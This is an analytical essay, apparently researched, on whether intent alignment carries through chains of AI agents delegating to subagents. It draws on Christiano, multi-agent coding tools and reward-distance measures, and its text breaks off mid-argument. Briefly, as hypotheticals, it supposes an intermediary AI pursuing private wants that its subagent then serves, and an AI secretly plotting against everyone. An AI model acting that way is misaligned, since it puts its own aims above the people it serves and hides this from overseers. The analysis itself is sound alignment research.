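# Whether intent alignment is transitive across chains of delegating AI agents

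## Intent alignment, delegation chains and the question of transitivity

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. The principal is the person or other AI on whose behalf it acts. Discussions of intent alignment are usually about one human and one AI, but people now often give a task to one AI, which hands parts of it to others. This raises the question of whether intent alignment is transitive. If it is, then whenever the first AI sincerely tries to serve the person and a second sincerely tries to serve the first, the second is also trying to serve the person.

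A human (H) gives work to an AI (A), which passes some of it to another AI (B). A is an intermediary, B is a subagent, and the message in which A passes a task to B is a handoff. H is A's principal, and A is B's principal. The question is whether B also serves H.

### Christiano's definition

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property "intent alignment", which helps to distinguish it from the many broader meanings of "alignment".

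The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant is no less aligned for misunderstanding an instruction, failing to foresee a side effect, foreseeing it but not realising that H would mind, or even building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Someone who knew everything about H would make fewer mistakes and so be a better assistant, but would be no more aligned. Alignment requires the assistant to aim at "what H wants" under that description, which philosophers call the *de dicto* reading.

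Christiano chose this narrow definition on purpose. He thought a broader one was defensible, but it would also cover problems such as working out what humans really want, which he considered less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

Christiano also conceded that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what an AI is "trying" to do, because its motives may differ from the objective that its training optimised. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans mostly do not aim to maximise it. Christiano found "what H wants" even harder to define. Both problems apply to A, the intermediary in a delegation chain, because A must try to do what H wants and B must try to do what A wants. B can therefore be aligned with A only if A has wants definite enough for B to serve, which the two-party case never required of an AI.

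### A delegation chain at work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an ordinary case. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has a Research feature for questions that need a lot of searching. Suppose a user asks which companies were working on AI agents in 2025. The request goes to a lead agent (A), which plans an approach, saves the plan, and starts several subagents, typically three to five, that work in parallel. It writes each subagent a handoff, which should contain an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. Each subagent (B) then searches the web, judges what it finds, refines its queries and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to request more. Finally, it passes everything to another agent, which matches claims to citations, and the user gets the finished report.

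Developers build such chains because they perform well on some tasks. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. However, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. In mid-2025, Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for this arrangement because coding has fewer parts that can be done in parallel.

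Coding tools now delegate routinely, though. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent often starts subagents without being asked. While it builds a new feature, for instance, it may send one subagent to trace how an existing service handles logins. Each subagent starts without the conversation history. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the tool's documentation, adds that the subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary. Two built-in types, one for searching code and one for research before planning, also start without the file in which users keep their standing instructions. Those subagents inherit the main conversation's permission rules, but they have little beyond the handoff from which to infer what H wants.

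Christiano cautions in his post that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the assistant is aligned with H. He had very weak systems in mind. A modern subagent can understand a person but often has no way to communicate with one, and it is less clear whether this also makes the question meaningless.

Chains can also run deeper than two AIs. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent, Codex, lets an agent start subagents by default but stops those subagents from starting their own. Users can raise this limit, at the risk that a broad instruction repeatedly sets off new rounds of agents. If the third-party blog claudefa.st quotes Claude Code's changelog correctly, Claude Code has let subagents start their own subagents since June 2026, up to five levels deep.

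Nobody seems to have published a count of how much work passes through subagents. The usage studies come close without quite reaching it:

- Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that weekly active users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and that over 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Those are agents that a person manages, so the figure says little about agents that other agents start.
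- OpenAI reported that by June 2026 its heaviest internal users, the top 1%, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, spread over parallel agents. No one can watch 60 hours of work in a day.
- Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). One prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred.

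The last finding is the most useful for the question of transitivity. People mostly leave decisions about how to do a task to A, and these seem to include whether to use a subagent and how to word its handoff. If so, H will often have no view about B and may not know that B exists.

### What "transitive" means

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. For example, "taller than" is transitive because if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carla, Ann must be taller than Carla. "Friend of" is not transitive, since Ann may be Bob's friend and Bob may be Carla's friend even though Ann and Carla have never met.

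For intent alignment, the question takes the form of a short argument:

1. A is aligned with H.
2. B is aligned with A.
3. Therefore, B is aligned with H.

Under Christiano's definition, the first premise is that A is trying to do what H wants A to do, and the second is that B is trying to do what A wants B to do. The conclusion is that B is trying to do what H wants B to do. If intent alignment is transitive, the premises guarantee the conclusion without any further facts about A, B or the handoff.

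The guarantee would then extend to chains of any length. Let C be an AI that receives work from B and is aligned with B. Steps 1 to 3 establish that B is aligned with H. The same argument, with B in place of A and C in place of B, establishes that C is aligned with H, and so on down the chain. Transitivity is attractive because a developer would only have to check each link, without separately checking whether the agent at the bottom is aligned with the person at the top.

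It is also a strong claim, because one possible case in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to refute it. Even if the claim is false, B might still be aligned with H in most real chains, just as many people are friends with their friends' friends although friendship is not transitive. Concluding that B is aligned with H would then require an additional premise, for instance that A tells B whom the task is for and B cares about that. Much of the disagreement about transitivity is about which additional premises one may take for granted.

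### An aligned chain and a successful one

Whether a chain is aligned is a separate question from whether it produces good results, as early versions of Anthropic's research system illustrate. The lead agent sometimes gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". On one occasion, a subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This served the user poorly, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any agent was trying to do something other than its assigned job, and Anthropic's remedy was to teach the lead agent to write fuller instructions. On Christiano's definition, this is a failure of competence and gives no reason to call any link misaligned.

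Conversely, B could write exactly the code H wanted without ever trying to do what H wants. This would happen if B cared only about passing whatever tests A had set, and the tests were good. Good results are therefore only weak evidence that B is aligned with H. They are better evidence when B still does what H wants in situations where the tests and H's wishes diverge.

A person's goals are also distinct from what the person wants an AI to do. H may want an agent to put all of H's savings into one company's shares and also want a secure retirement. An AI that buys the shares is doing what H wants it to do, but H may still end up worse off. Intent alignment in Christiano's sense concerns what H wants the AI to do, so even a chain that is aligned from top to bottom can leave H's larger goals unmet.

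### Why people ask

Transitivity matters partly for practical reasons. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation from one AI to another as a problem in its own right and expect it to become far more common. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For a current AI system, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of that zone, and the system complies with any request within them. In a chain from A to B to C, a slight mismatch with the original intent can then travel a long way, because each agent passes the task on without questioning it. This argument is based on how such systems work, and the paper does not measure how often the problem occurs. The problem can arise without bad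 motives anywhere in the chain, and Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They propose that agents should recognise when a request is ambiguous enough that they should challenge the delegator or ask a human.

Interest in the question also comes from a dispute about whether humans will stay in control of their societies. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and several co-authors set out the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose control without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well because they could not function without human participation, and that this dependence ends once AIs do the work more cheaply. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. On this view, institutions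 that try to keep humans involved will lose ground to those that do not. Proponents conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to keep humans in control.

Critics reply that it would solve most of the problem. If people had AIs that were really aligned with them, they could ask where a proposed arrangement would lead, and the AIs would warn them if it led to their disempowerment. Owners and voters could have AIs represent their interests in detail and at little cost. Some add that AIs will probably be aligned well enough for their makers to prevent gross deception fairly easily, both by those AIs and by their descendants.

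Transitivity matters here because the argument also covers A's descendants. The person deals with A, but by the time the thesis becomes pressing, most of the work of running a firm or a ministry falls to AIs that A or its subagents have directed or built. The critics infer from A's alignment with a human that all of these AIs serve the human too. That inference is sound if intent alignment is transitive and each AI is aligned with the one above it. If intent alignment is not transitive, the critics need a separate reason to think that the later AIs serve the human, such as humans aligning each of them directly or A making sure that B serves H as well as A. Proponents of the thesis doubt that A could always make sure of this, since even a sincere AI might build a successor that it is only fairly confident of having aligned.

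Transitivity would not settle the whole dispute in the critics' favour. As the proponents point out, companies and governments develop and deploy most AI systems, and their interests can diverge from those of the people in them. If A serves a company's interest in growth, perfect transitivity would only ensure that every subagent below A serves that interest too.

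## Why two aligned links do not logically give an aligned chain

In the argument about heights, both premises are about Bob's height, which connects Ann to Carla. The argument for transitivity looks similar, but its premises have no such shared fact. The first is about what A is *trying to do*, and the second is about what A *wants B to do*. H does not appear in the second premise. A conclusion about B and H therefore needs further premises about how A's wishes for B depend on A's service to H, and about what B has in mind when it serves A.

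### Apples, oranges and a second AI

Christiano illustrates his definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* with an example in which A goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants if that phrase is read *de dicto*, because A is aiming at whatever H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. This is no longer true if the phrase is read *de re*, because A is specifically trying to buy apples, which H doesn't want. Christiano counts A as aligned.

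The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* introduces this kind of ambiguity with a sentence from W. V. Quine, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". This may mean only that Ralph thinks there are spies (*de dicto*), or it may mean that he takes a particular person to be a spy (*de re*), in which case the FBI would have a reason to talk to Ralph. Aims can be ambiguous in much the same way. If A hasn't yet found out which fruit H likes, it can already be trying to buy what H wants without trying to buy any particular fruit.

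Now suppose that A, still thinking of apples, sends B to the shop with the message "buy a kilo of apples". B aims to do whatever A wants, correctly concludes that A wants apples, and buys them, so B is aligned with A. A is aligned with H, but B is not trying to do what H wants on either reading. B is trying to buy apples, which H doesn't want, and it isn't aiming at "what H wants" under that description because it has never heard of H. Intent alignment is therefore not transitive under Christiano's definition.

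The *de dicto* conclusion would be false even if A were right and H did like apples. B's errand would then be exactly what H wants done, and if H were happy for B to do it, the *de re* conclusion would be true. But B would have the same message, the same aim and the same ignorance of H as before. If B wasn't trying to serve H in the first version of the story, a change in H's taste can't make it start.

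The difference also affects whom B asks when it is unsure. Christiano's aligned AI decides whether to ask H about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying H would find the question. If the shop sells both red and green apples, B decides whether to ask A by weighing how much the choice matters to A and how annoying A would find the question. B would ask H only if it thought A wanted it to.

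### Why the two descriptions are not interchangeable

Someone might try to repair the argument by adding that the two sets of wishes coincide:

1. B is trying to do what A wants B to do.
2. What A wants B to do is what H wants B to do.
3. Therefore, B is trying to do what H wants B to do.

This swaps one description of the same errand for another. Such swaps usually keep a statement true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* points out, if Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, and Istanbul is Constantinople, then Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. But they seem to fail in reports of what someone thinks or wants. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and she would like a date with him. She doesn't know that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent, and it seems false that she believes Clark can fly or that she would like a date with Clark.

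"Trying" behaves like "believing" and "wanting" here, so the repaired argument fails on the *de dicto* reading. It works on the *de re* reading, which allows swapping one description of a thing for another description of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sally, who sees a man laughing across the room and thinks he is happy, without realising that he is her brother. Sally believes of her brother that he is happy, even though she would not put it that way. Similarly, it is true of the errand H wants done that B is trying to do it, even if B would never describe the errand that way.

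Philosophers disagree about how far the failure extends. Some hold that a name contributes nothing to a belief except the thing it names, which would mean that Lois does believe that Clark can fly. The case of B doesn't depend on this dispute, because "what H wants" is a description, and even on that view a description such as "Sally's brother" can't be freely exchanged for the man's name.

Lois would conclude that Clark could fly if someone told her he was Superman, but B could accept that A's wishes matched H's and still aim at A's wishes as before. Similarly, a courier may know that a parcel will delight its recipient and still be trying only to satisfy the sender.

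The match between A's wishes and H's is also usually accidental, meaning that it could have been otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a garage that holds three cars, which happen to be the only three Bentley racing cars of the 1920s. "Car in the garage" and "Bentley racing car" then pick out the same cars, but they would not if the owner had bought a Bugatti instead. "What A wants" and "what H wants" can likewise match for today's shopping. An aim, however, also covers what an agent would do if things were different. If A took a liking to pears and wanted some for itself, a B that aims at what A wants would fetch pears, while a B that aims at what H wants would have no reason to.

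### Four premises that close the gaps

The *de re* conclusion does follow if one adds four premises. In each case below, one premise fails while the other three hold, and B does something H doesn't want it to do.

1. **A is right about H.** What A believes H wants done, down to the part it gives to B, is what H really wants done. This fails when H wants oranges and A thinks H wants apples.
2. **B is right about A.** What B believes A wants from it is what A really wants from it. Suppose H wants cooking apples for a pie, and A knows this but asks B only for "apples". B brings back eating apples.
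3. **A's service to H wholly determines what A wants from B.** A has no wants of its own left over that B might serve. Suppose A knows that H wants good apples, but also wants to look thrifty, and so wants B to buy the cheapest in the shop, however bruised. B does as A wishes.
4. **H is content that B should do it.** What H wants A to do may differ from what H wants B to do. Suppose H asks A to write a reference for a student whom A has tutored for a year. A gives its notes to B, which writes exactly the letter H had in mind. But H wanted A to write it itself, because A knows the student.

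With all four in place, the proof is short. Let *b* be the particular thing that B is trying to do.

- B is aligned with A, so *b* is what B believes A wants from it.
- B is right about A, so *b* is what A really wants from it.
- A is aligned with H, so its service to H consists in trying to do what it believes H wants. That service wholly determines what A wants from B, so *b* is part of what A believes H wants done.
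- A is right about H, so *b* is part of what H really wants done.
- H is content that B should do that part, so *b* is something H wants B to do.

The last step assumes that if H wants a thing done and is content for B to do it, then H wants B to do it. People normally talk this way. Someone who orders a taxi wants whichever driver turns up to take them to the station, even if they had no view about that driver beforehand. Similarly, H can want B to do something without knowing that B exists, provided H would be content to learn that B was doing it.

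The premise that A is right about H requires A to know more than H's tastes. If A sends B to a shop that has closed for the day, A may know exactly which apples H likes but is wrong about what H wants done, since H doesn't want anyone to walk to a closed shop. A strong enough version of this premise would also cover H's views about B, because an A that knew all of H's wishes would know that it had to write the reference itself. The two premises are still worth separating, because A can know exactly what H wants done without having considered whether H minds who does it.

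The premise about A's own wants is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because "A is trying to do what H wants" doesn't rule out A trying to do other things as well. In the discussion under his post, Christiano considered a stricter version, in which A is aligned with H if *everything* A is trying to do is what H wants, though he wasn't satisfied with that either. The stricter version would exclude the thrifty A, which is trying to look thrifty, but it would not exclude wishes that A never acts on. Because B is trying to do what A wants, it may act on wishes that A has sensibly left alone. For example, an office worker might want the room with the window but never try to get it, and then an eager new junior might notice and arrange the move.

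Reading "aligned" *de re* throughout doesn't make alignment transitive either. That reading builds the two premises about accuracy into the definition, since A counts as aligned with H only if what A is trying to do is in fact what H wants, and likewise for B and A. But A could still have wants of its own, and H could still object to B.

The four premises are sufficient but not necessary for the *de re* conclusion. For example, A might wrongly ask for apples, and B might mishear and bring back the oranges that H wanted. The argument needs three more premises for each AI added to the chain. If B passes part of the errand to a third AI, C, then C must be right about B, B's service to A must wholly determine what B wants from C, and H must be content that C does the work. This makes seven premises for three AIs.

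### What the *de dicto* conclusion needs

The four premises require B to be right about A, but they set no other condition on how B thinks of its task. All four can be true even if B has never heard of H, as in the version of the shopping trip in which H likes apples. They therefore don't imply that B is trying to do what H wants *de dicto*, which also requires B to aim at H's wishes as such.

This extra premise is very close to the conclusion, so an argument must explain why it would hold rather than assume it. A developer might train B to look out for the human at the top of the chain, or A might tell B whom the apples are for and ask it to try to give H what H wants. In the second case, B takes on H's wishes as an aim, though perhaps only for as long as A wants it to.

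Another response is that one should ask about the chain as a whole instead of B. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that it is somewhat unclear what the "alignment" of several AI systems should mean. It could mean that each system is aligned with its own stakeholders, or that the composite system is aligned. If only the composite system's alignment counts, B's ignorance of H may not matter.

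Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether a system of several agents can be said to try to do anything. They considered an AI that imitates a well-meaning human and questions a much more powerful question-answering AI. Some of the questions trigger dangerous behaviour in the second AI. One commenter thought the imitation was aligned but the pair had no single motivation. Christiano replied that, so far as "trying" is a useful concept, it applies just as well to systems of many agents as to one agent. He considered the pair misaligned in situations where the imitation would ask a question that triggers the dangerous behaviour. On his view, it makes sense to ask what A and B are trying to do together, but the pair being aligned does not imply that B is aligned.

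### The dispute over the word

In the same comment thread, people argued at length about whether "alignment" should have the *de dicto* meaning at all. One commenter objected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had helped to popularise the word, had been using it more broadly. A site associated with MIRI defined it as the whole research topic of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes. A reader who had learned the word there and then saw Christiano express optimism about alignment would think he was optimistic about a much larger set of problems. The commenter also noted that MIRI had once described an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and argued that most people would say an AI that correctly brings oranges does this more reliably than one that sincerely brings apples.

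Christiano answered that nobody could want a definition under which an aligned AI never pursues a harmful subgoal, because that would require perfect knowledge of the world, so everyone must be using some milder standard. He also thought that most people discussing alignment, including people at MIRI, meant pointing an AI in the right direction, which is close to his own definition. He wasn't very attached to the word and mainly wanted *some* term for the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* he recalls that he used to call this problem part of "the control problem" and used "the alignment problem" for building AIs that share human values.

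The harder objection concerned where honest error ends. Another commenter asked whether an AI is still trying to do what H wants if it infers H's preferences from H's behaviour, but relies on such poor assumptions about human behaviour that its picture of H is entirely wrong. Christiano had offered two clear cases in an earlier exchange. An AI that fails to notice that some of its computations are morally wrong, perhaps because they involve suffering minds, is trying to do what its operator wants and making a moral error. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not, and its secrecy shows that it knows this. He had no formal definition to sort the cases in between. The objection makes the *de dicto* reading less clear-cut than the shopping trip suggests.

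The participants nearly agreed on vocabulary. Christiano offered to say "*de dicto* value alignment" when precision was needed, and he and his critic were both willing to use "beneficial AI" for the broad topic and "alignment" for the narrow one if everyone else did too. Others did not adopt this usage, and one participant in a later discussion had given up on a uniform meaning and recommended saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters.

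Even that pair of terms runs several differences together. In a separate discussion, someone asking about terminology distinguished four things an AI might do. Suppose H asks for a cake but has a deeper goal of eating less sugar:

| | The AI intends it | The AI achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **What H wants the AI to do** | It tries to bring H a cake | H gets the cake |
| **H's true goals** | It tries to help H eat less sugar | H eats less sugar |

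Christiano's definition belongs in the top left. People disagreed about the rest. One respondent used "outcome alignment" for an AI whose effects match what is good, which suggests the bottom right. Another preferred the term for the top right, and treated the bottom row as a special case of the top one, in which H wants the AI to work out H's true goals and pursue them.

Christiano's use of "want" also makes the rows more similar. He explained in the comments that he meant an idealised sort of wanting that is hard to define, and that "truly" would only add emphasis. The rows still differ in scope. As another participant pointed out, an employer may care a great deal that their elderly parents are well looked after without wanting an employee to do it.

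If we idealise what H wants, it is natural to idealise what A wants too. In the shopping example, A wants apples only because it thinks H does, so in the idealised sense A may want B to buy oranges. B could act on this if it knew about H's tastes and A's reasons, but not if all it had been told was "buy a kilo of apples".

Using another definition of "aligned" from the table doesn't by itself make alignment transitive. Suppose "aligned" means that an AI *achieves* what its principal wants it to do. A might bring H the cake while also getting B to do something for A's own purposes. Each AI has then achieved what its principal wanted, but H never wanted B to do what it did. The definitions in the bottom row don't make alignment transitive either, unless A's true goals are the same as H's.

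### Whether it matters what B has in mind

The *de dicto* conclusion is about B's state of mind, so its failure may seem harmless. If the four premises hold, H still gets the right fruit from an AI that H is happy to have fetch it. H can also check the fruit, whereas nobody can easily check B's motives.

For a single errand, it is reasonable for B not to care why it was asked, particularly if someone inspects the result. It may even be better for B to leave H out of its aims. If B knows only that the apples are for H, and remembers reading that H likes oranges, it might sincerely bring oranges and ruin the pie. A subagent with a one-line briefing usually knows less about H than A does, and it can do harm by second-guessing a correct instruction.

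The reply is a weaker reason to trust a chain over many errands. *De re* alignment applies to one particular thing that B is trying to do, and the four premises have to hold again at every handoff. When one of them fails, a B that aims only at A's wishes has no reason of its own to correct the problem. This is most serious when A has wants of its own. If A wants the bruised apples, B will help to get them, and will do so more effectively the better it understands A. If B aimed at H's wishes instead, it would have a reason to object, or at least to ask whether H minds bruises. It could act on that reason only if it knew something about H, so giving B the right aim is of limited use unless the handoff also specifies who the apples are for and why that person wants them.

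## Chains in which each AI shares the values of its principal

B could serve H without thinking about H if B wanted the same things. Many discussions of alignment count an AI as aligned when its own preferences match its principal's, a property called value alignment. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe an idealised benchmark in which the principal and agent have the same goals.

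On this definition, the argument for transitivity has the shared fact that it lacked before, because both premises are about A's preferences.

### Exact matches

If A wants exactly what H wants, and B wants exactly what A wants, then B wants exactly what H wants. The same holds for a chain of any length, because identity is transitive.

Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Two agents can have the same preferences even if their numbers differ, since one agent's numbers can be a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Sharing preferences in this sense is still transitive. If A's utilities are 2h + 5, where h stands for H's utilities, and B's are three times A's plus 1, then B's are 6h + 16, which still express H's preferences.

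An exact match also removes some of the gaps in the argument about intent alignment. A can't have a private wish to look thrifty, since H would have to share it. If H wants A to write the student's reference personally, then B wants that too, and B should hand the job back to A. B can still be wrong about how to get what it wants, but on this definition those mistakes are failures of competence.

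Korinek and Balwit describe a similar chain that starts with society instead of a single person. If a perfect altruist shares society's preferences and operates an AI that shares the altruist's, the AI serves society. They warn that if the altruist is wrong about what society prefers, the chain fails and the supposed altruist becomes a dictator.

Real principals often have gaps in their preferences. Korinek and Balwit point out that members of a society may agree that X is better than Y and Z without agreeing on how Y compares with Z. An AI could fit such a principal in either of two ways:

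- **It adopts every ranking its principal has**, and may add rankings of its own where the principal has none. This is transitive, since B adopts all of A's rankings, including those A adopted from H.
- **It merely avoids contradicting its principal.** This is not transitive. If H prefers X to Y, A has no view and B prefers Y to X, then neither AI contradicts its own principal, but B contradicts H.

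### Close matches measured as a distance

An AI's preferences will rarely match anyone's exactly. Suppose people count two agents as aligned if their preferences differ by no more than 0.1 on some scale. This relation isn't transitive, because A could differ from H by 0.1 and B could differ from A by another 0.1 in the same direction. But the damage has a limit if the scale is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality:

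d(H, B) ≤ d(H, A) + d(A, B)

This means that the direct route from H to B is never longer than the route through A. If each of the two links has length 0.1, B is therefore at most 0.2 from H. With *n* links of length *e*, the last AI is at most *n* × *e* from H.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, propose a measure that can be checked against this condition. In a delegation game, several people each leave their decisions to their own AI, and the AIs then interact. For example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car's objective favours the motorway, though its passenger may prefer the beachfront view.

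To compare a passenger with a car, Sourbut and colleagues first standardise both utility functions. They subtract a constant, such as the average, and divide by the function's size, so that differences of scale drop out. If *h* and *a* are the standardised functions of H and A, their alignment is

1 − ½‖*h* − *a*‖

where the bars stand for the size, or norm, of the difference. The result is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. Misalignment is the remaining part, ½‖*h* − *a*‖.

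Misalignment in this sense obeys the triangle inequality, because *h* − *b* is the sum of *h* − *a* and *a* − *b*, and the norm of a sum is never greater than the sum of the norms. If two links each score 0.9 for alignment, the alignment between H and B is therefore at least 0.8. Sourbut and colleagues pair each person with exactly one AI and leave other arrangements to future work, but this calculation depends only on their measure.

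They also prove an upper limit on how much worse the humans do than they could have done. Part of this limit is proportional to misalignment, so in a chain where only B acts, that part grows at most in proportion to the number of links. The rest depends on how capable the AIs are and how well they cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game with several humans in which every AI is competent and perfectly aligned with its own principal, but the principals lose nearly everything at stake because the AIs fail to cooperate.

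Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed similar distances between reward functions, which score each step that an AI takes. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains that comparing the scores directly can be very misleading. Doubling every reward produces a function that is far from the original but favours the same behaviour, while a function with tiny rewards is close to its own negative, which favours the opposite behaviour.

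*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC, a distance that avoids this. EPIC first removes a kind of bonus for intermediate progress that doesn't change which behaviour is best. It then converts the correlation ρ between what remains of the two reward functions into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Skalse and colleagues show that this equals half the norm of the difference between two standardised functions. EPIC therefore has the same form as the measure for delegation games, and obeys the triangle inequality for the same reason.

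Gleave and colleagues suggest a use of the triangle inequality that resembles a delegation chain. If consulting the true reward takes a lot of resources, researchers can build a proxy close to it and compare other reward functions with the proxy. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and another function is within 0.1 of the proxy, that function must be within 0.15 of the true reward. Not every plausible measure allows this. For example, NPEC, one of the alternatives they tested, does not satisfy their definition of a distance.

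A small distance is useful only if it limits how much H can lose. Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC does not limit this loss in the way that matters, and propose a family of distances, STARC, that does. If B switches to a course of action it likes at least as much as its current one, H's loss, as a share of the range between H's best and worst prospects, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. All STARC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the limit on H's loss across a chain is proportional to the sum of the distances along its links.

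Distances can be added up only if each link is measured over the same outcomes, with the same weights. Suppose H prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears, while A prefers apples to pears and pears to oranges. The two look identical as long as the shop has apples, because both choose them. A developer who tested A against H in shops with apples, and B against A in shops without them, would learn little about whether B matches H.

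Measurement error also accumulates. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a transformed but equivalent version of it, although the true distance was 0. They estimated a distance of 1.71 between the function and its exact opposite. The estimates ranked the functions correctly, but a developer who added such estimates along a chain would greatly overstate the misalignment.

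### Close matches measured as a correlation

Alignment can also be measured as a correlation *r* between two agents' utilities, where 1 means the same preferences and −1 means opposite ones. Correlation is not transitive, so even if both links in a chain of three agents have positive correlations, the first and last agents' utilities can be negatively correlated. *Paradoxes in Film Ratings* gives an example from real data. Newer films in its sample tended to be longer (0.51), and longer films tended to have higher ratings (0.32), but newer films tended to have slightly lower ratings (−0.15), though this last correlation could be due to chance.

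To see how bad things can get, treat the standardised utilities *h*, *a* and *b* as arrows of length 1, so that the correlation between two of them is their inner product. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between H and A, and *r*₂ the correlation between A and B. Each of *h* and *b* then has a part that lies along *a* and a part at right angles to it:

- *h* = *r*₁*a* + √(1 − *r*₁²) *p*
- *b* = *r*₂*a* + √(1 − *r*₂²) *q*

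Here *p* and *q* are arrows of length 1 at right angles to *a*. Multiplying out gives the correlation between H and B:

*r*₁*r*₂ + √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)) × (*p*·*q*)

The last factor, *p*·*q*, can be anything from −1 to 1. The lowest possible correlation is therefore

*r*₁*r*₂ − √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

With 0.9 on each link, this is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62.

*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) treats correlations as angles, which makes longer chains easier to think about. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and in the worst case the angles add up. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so the two ends of a chain with four such links can be about 103 degrees apart, past the 90 degrees at which correlation falls to zero.

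| Links | 0.9 per link, worst case | 0.9 per link, unrelated errors | 0.7 per link, worst case | 0.7 per link, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.73 | −0.73 | 0.34 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 0.66 | −1.00 | 0.24 |

Two positive links guarantee a positive result only if their squares add up to more than 1, as a post on R-bloggers notes. Two links of 0.7 fall just short, because their squares add up to 0.98. In a chain of ten equal links, each would need to be about 0.99 for the same guarantee.

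These figures are consistent with the triangle inequality. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the average and use the Euclidean norm, which makes their misalignment measure √((1 − *r*)/2), the same formula as in EPIC. A correlation of 0.9 is a misalignment of 0.22, so two such links have a combined misalignment of at most 0.45, which means a correlation of at least 0.60. The direct calculation gives a slightly better guarantee of 0.62. The triangle inequality can fail if 1 − *r* is treated as the distance, because two links that are each off by 0.1 can together be off by 0.38.

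The worst case occurs only when B differs from A in the same way that A already differs from H. If the two departures are unrelated, *p*·*q* is zero and the correlations multiply. A commenter on the LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive?* notes that this product is a sensible estimate only for someone who knows nothing else about the three variables, and that a model of what causes the correlations would give a better estimate.

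With AI systems, there is some reason to worry that each link will drift in the same direction, because the same training method could make every model value speed over care slightly more than its principal does. The chain would then approach the worst case. But if A is too hasty and B is more careful than A, B may be closer to H than A is.

### Leaving every decision to an AI, or only one

H can benefit from delegating to an AI whose values don't perfectly match H's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) finds that how much mismatch a principal should accept, given that the AI may know more, depends on whether the principal delegates every decision or only some.

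H is willing to hand over every decision to A if, for any set of options, H expects A's choice to be at least as good for H as any option H could pick in advance. If A shares H's values, this requires H to defer completely to A's expectations. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if A's values may differ from H's, H must also expect H's and A's preferences to match almost perfectly. Once H learned what A believes and values, H could never strictly prefer one option to another unless A did too. H would also have to consider one event at least as likely as another whenever A considers it more likely.

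The proof constructs a decision that would go wrong. Suppose that for one possible combination of A's beliefs and values, H would prefer *x* but A would choose *y*. Take two options that are identical except when A has that combination, in which case one yields *x* and the other *y*. H would do worse on average by leaving this choice to A, so H isn't willing to leave *every* choice to A. The theorem assumes that options can be combined in this way, that A is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that A might choose either way when indifferent. It also assumes that two fixed results, one of which H prefers to the other, are available whatever happens.

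Herrmann and colleagues consider a single delegation, but their theorem also has a consequence for a second one. Suppose H would leave every decision to A and is certain that A would leave every decision to B.

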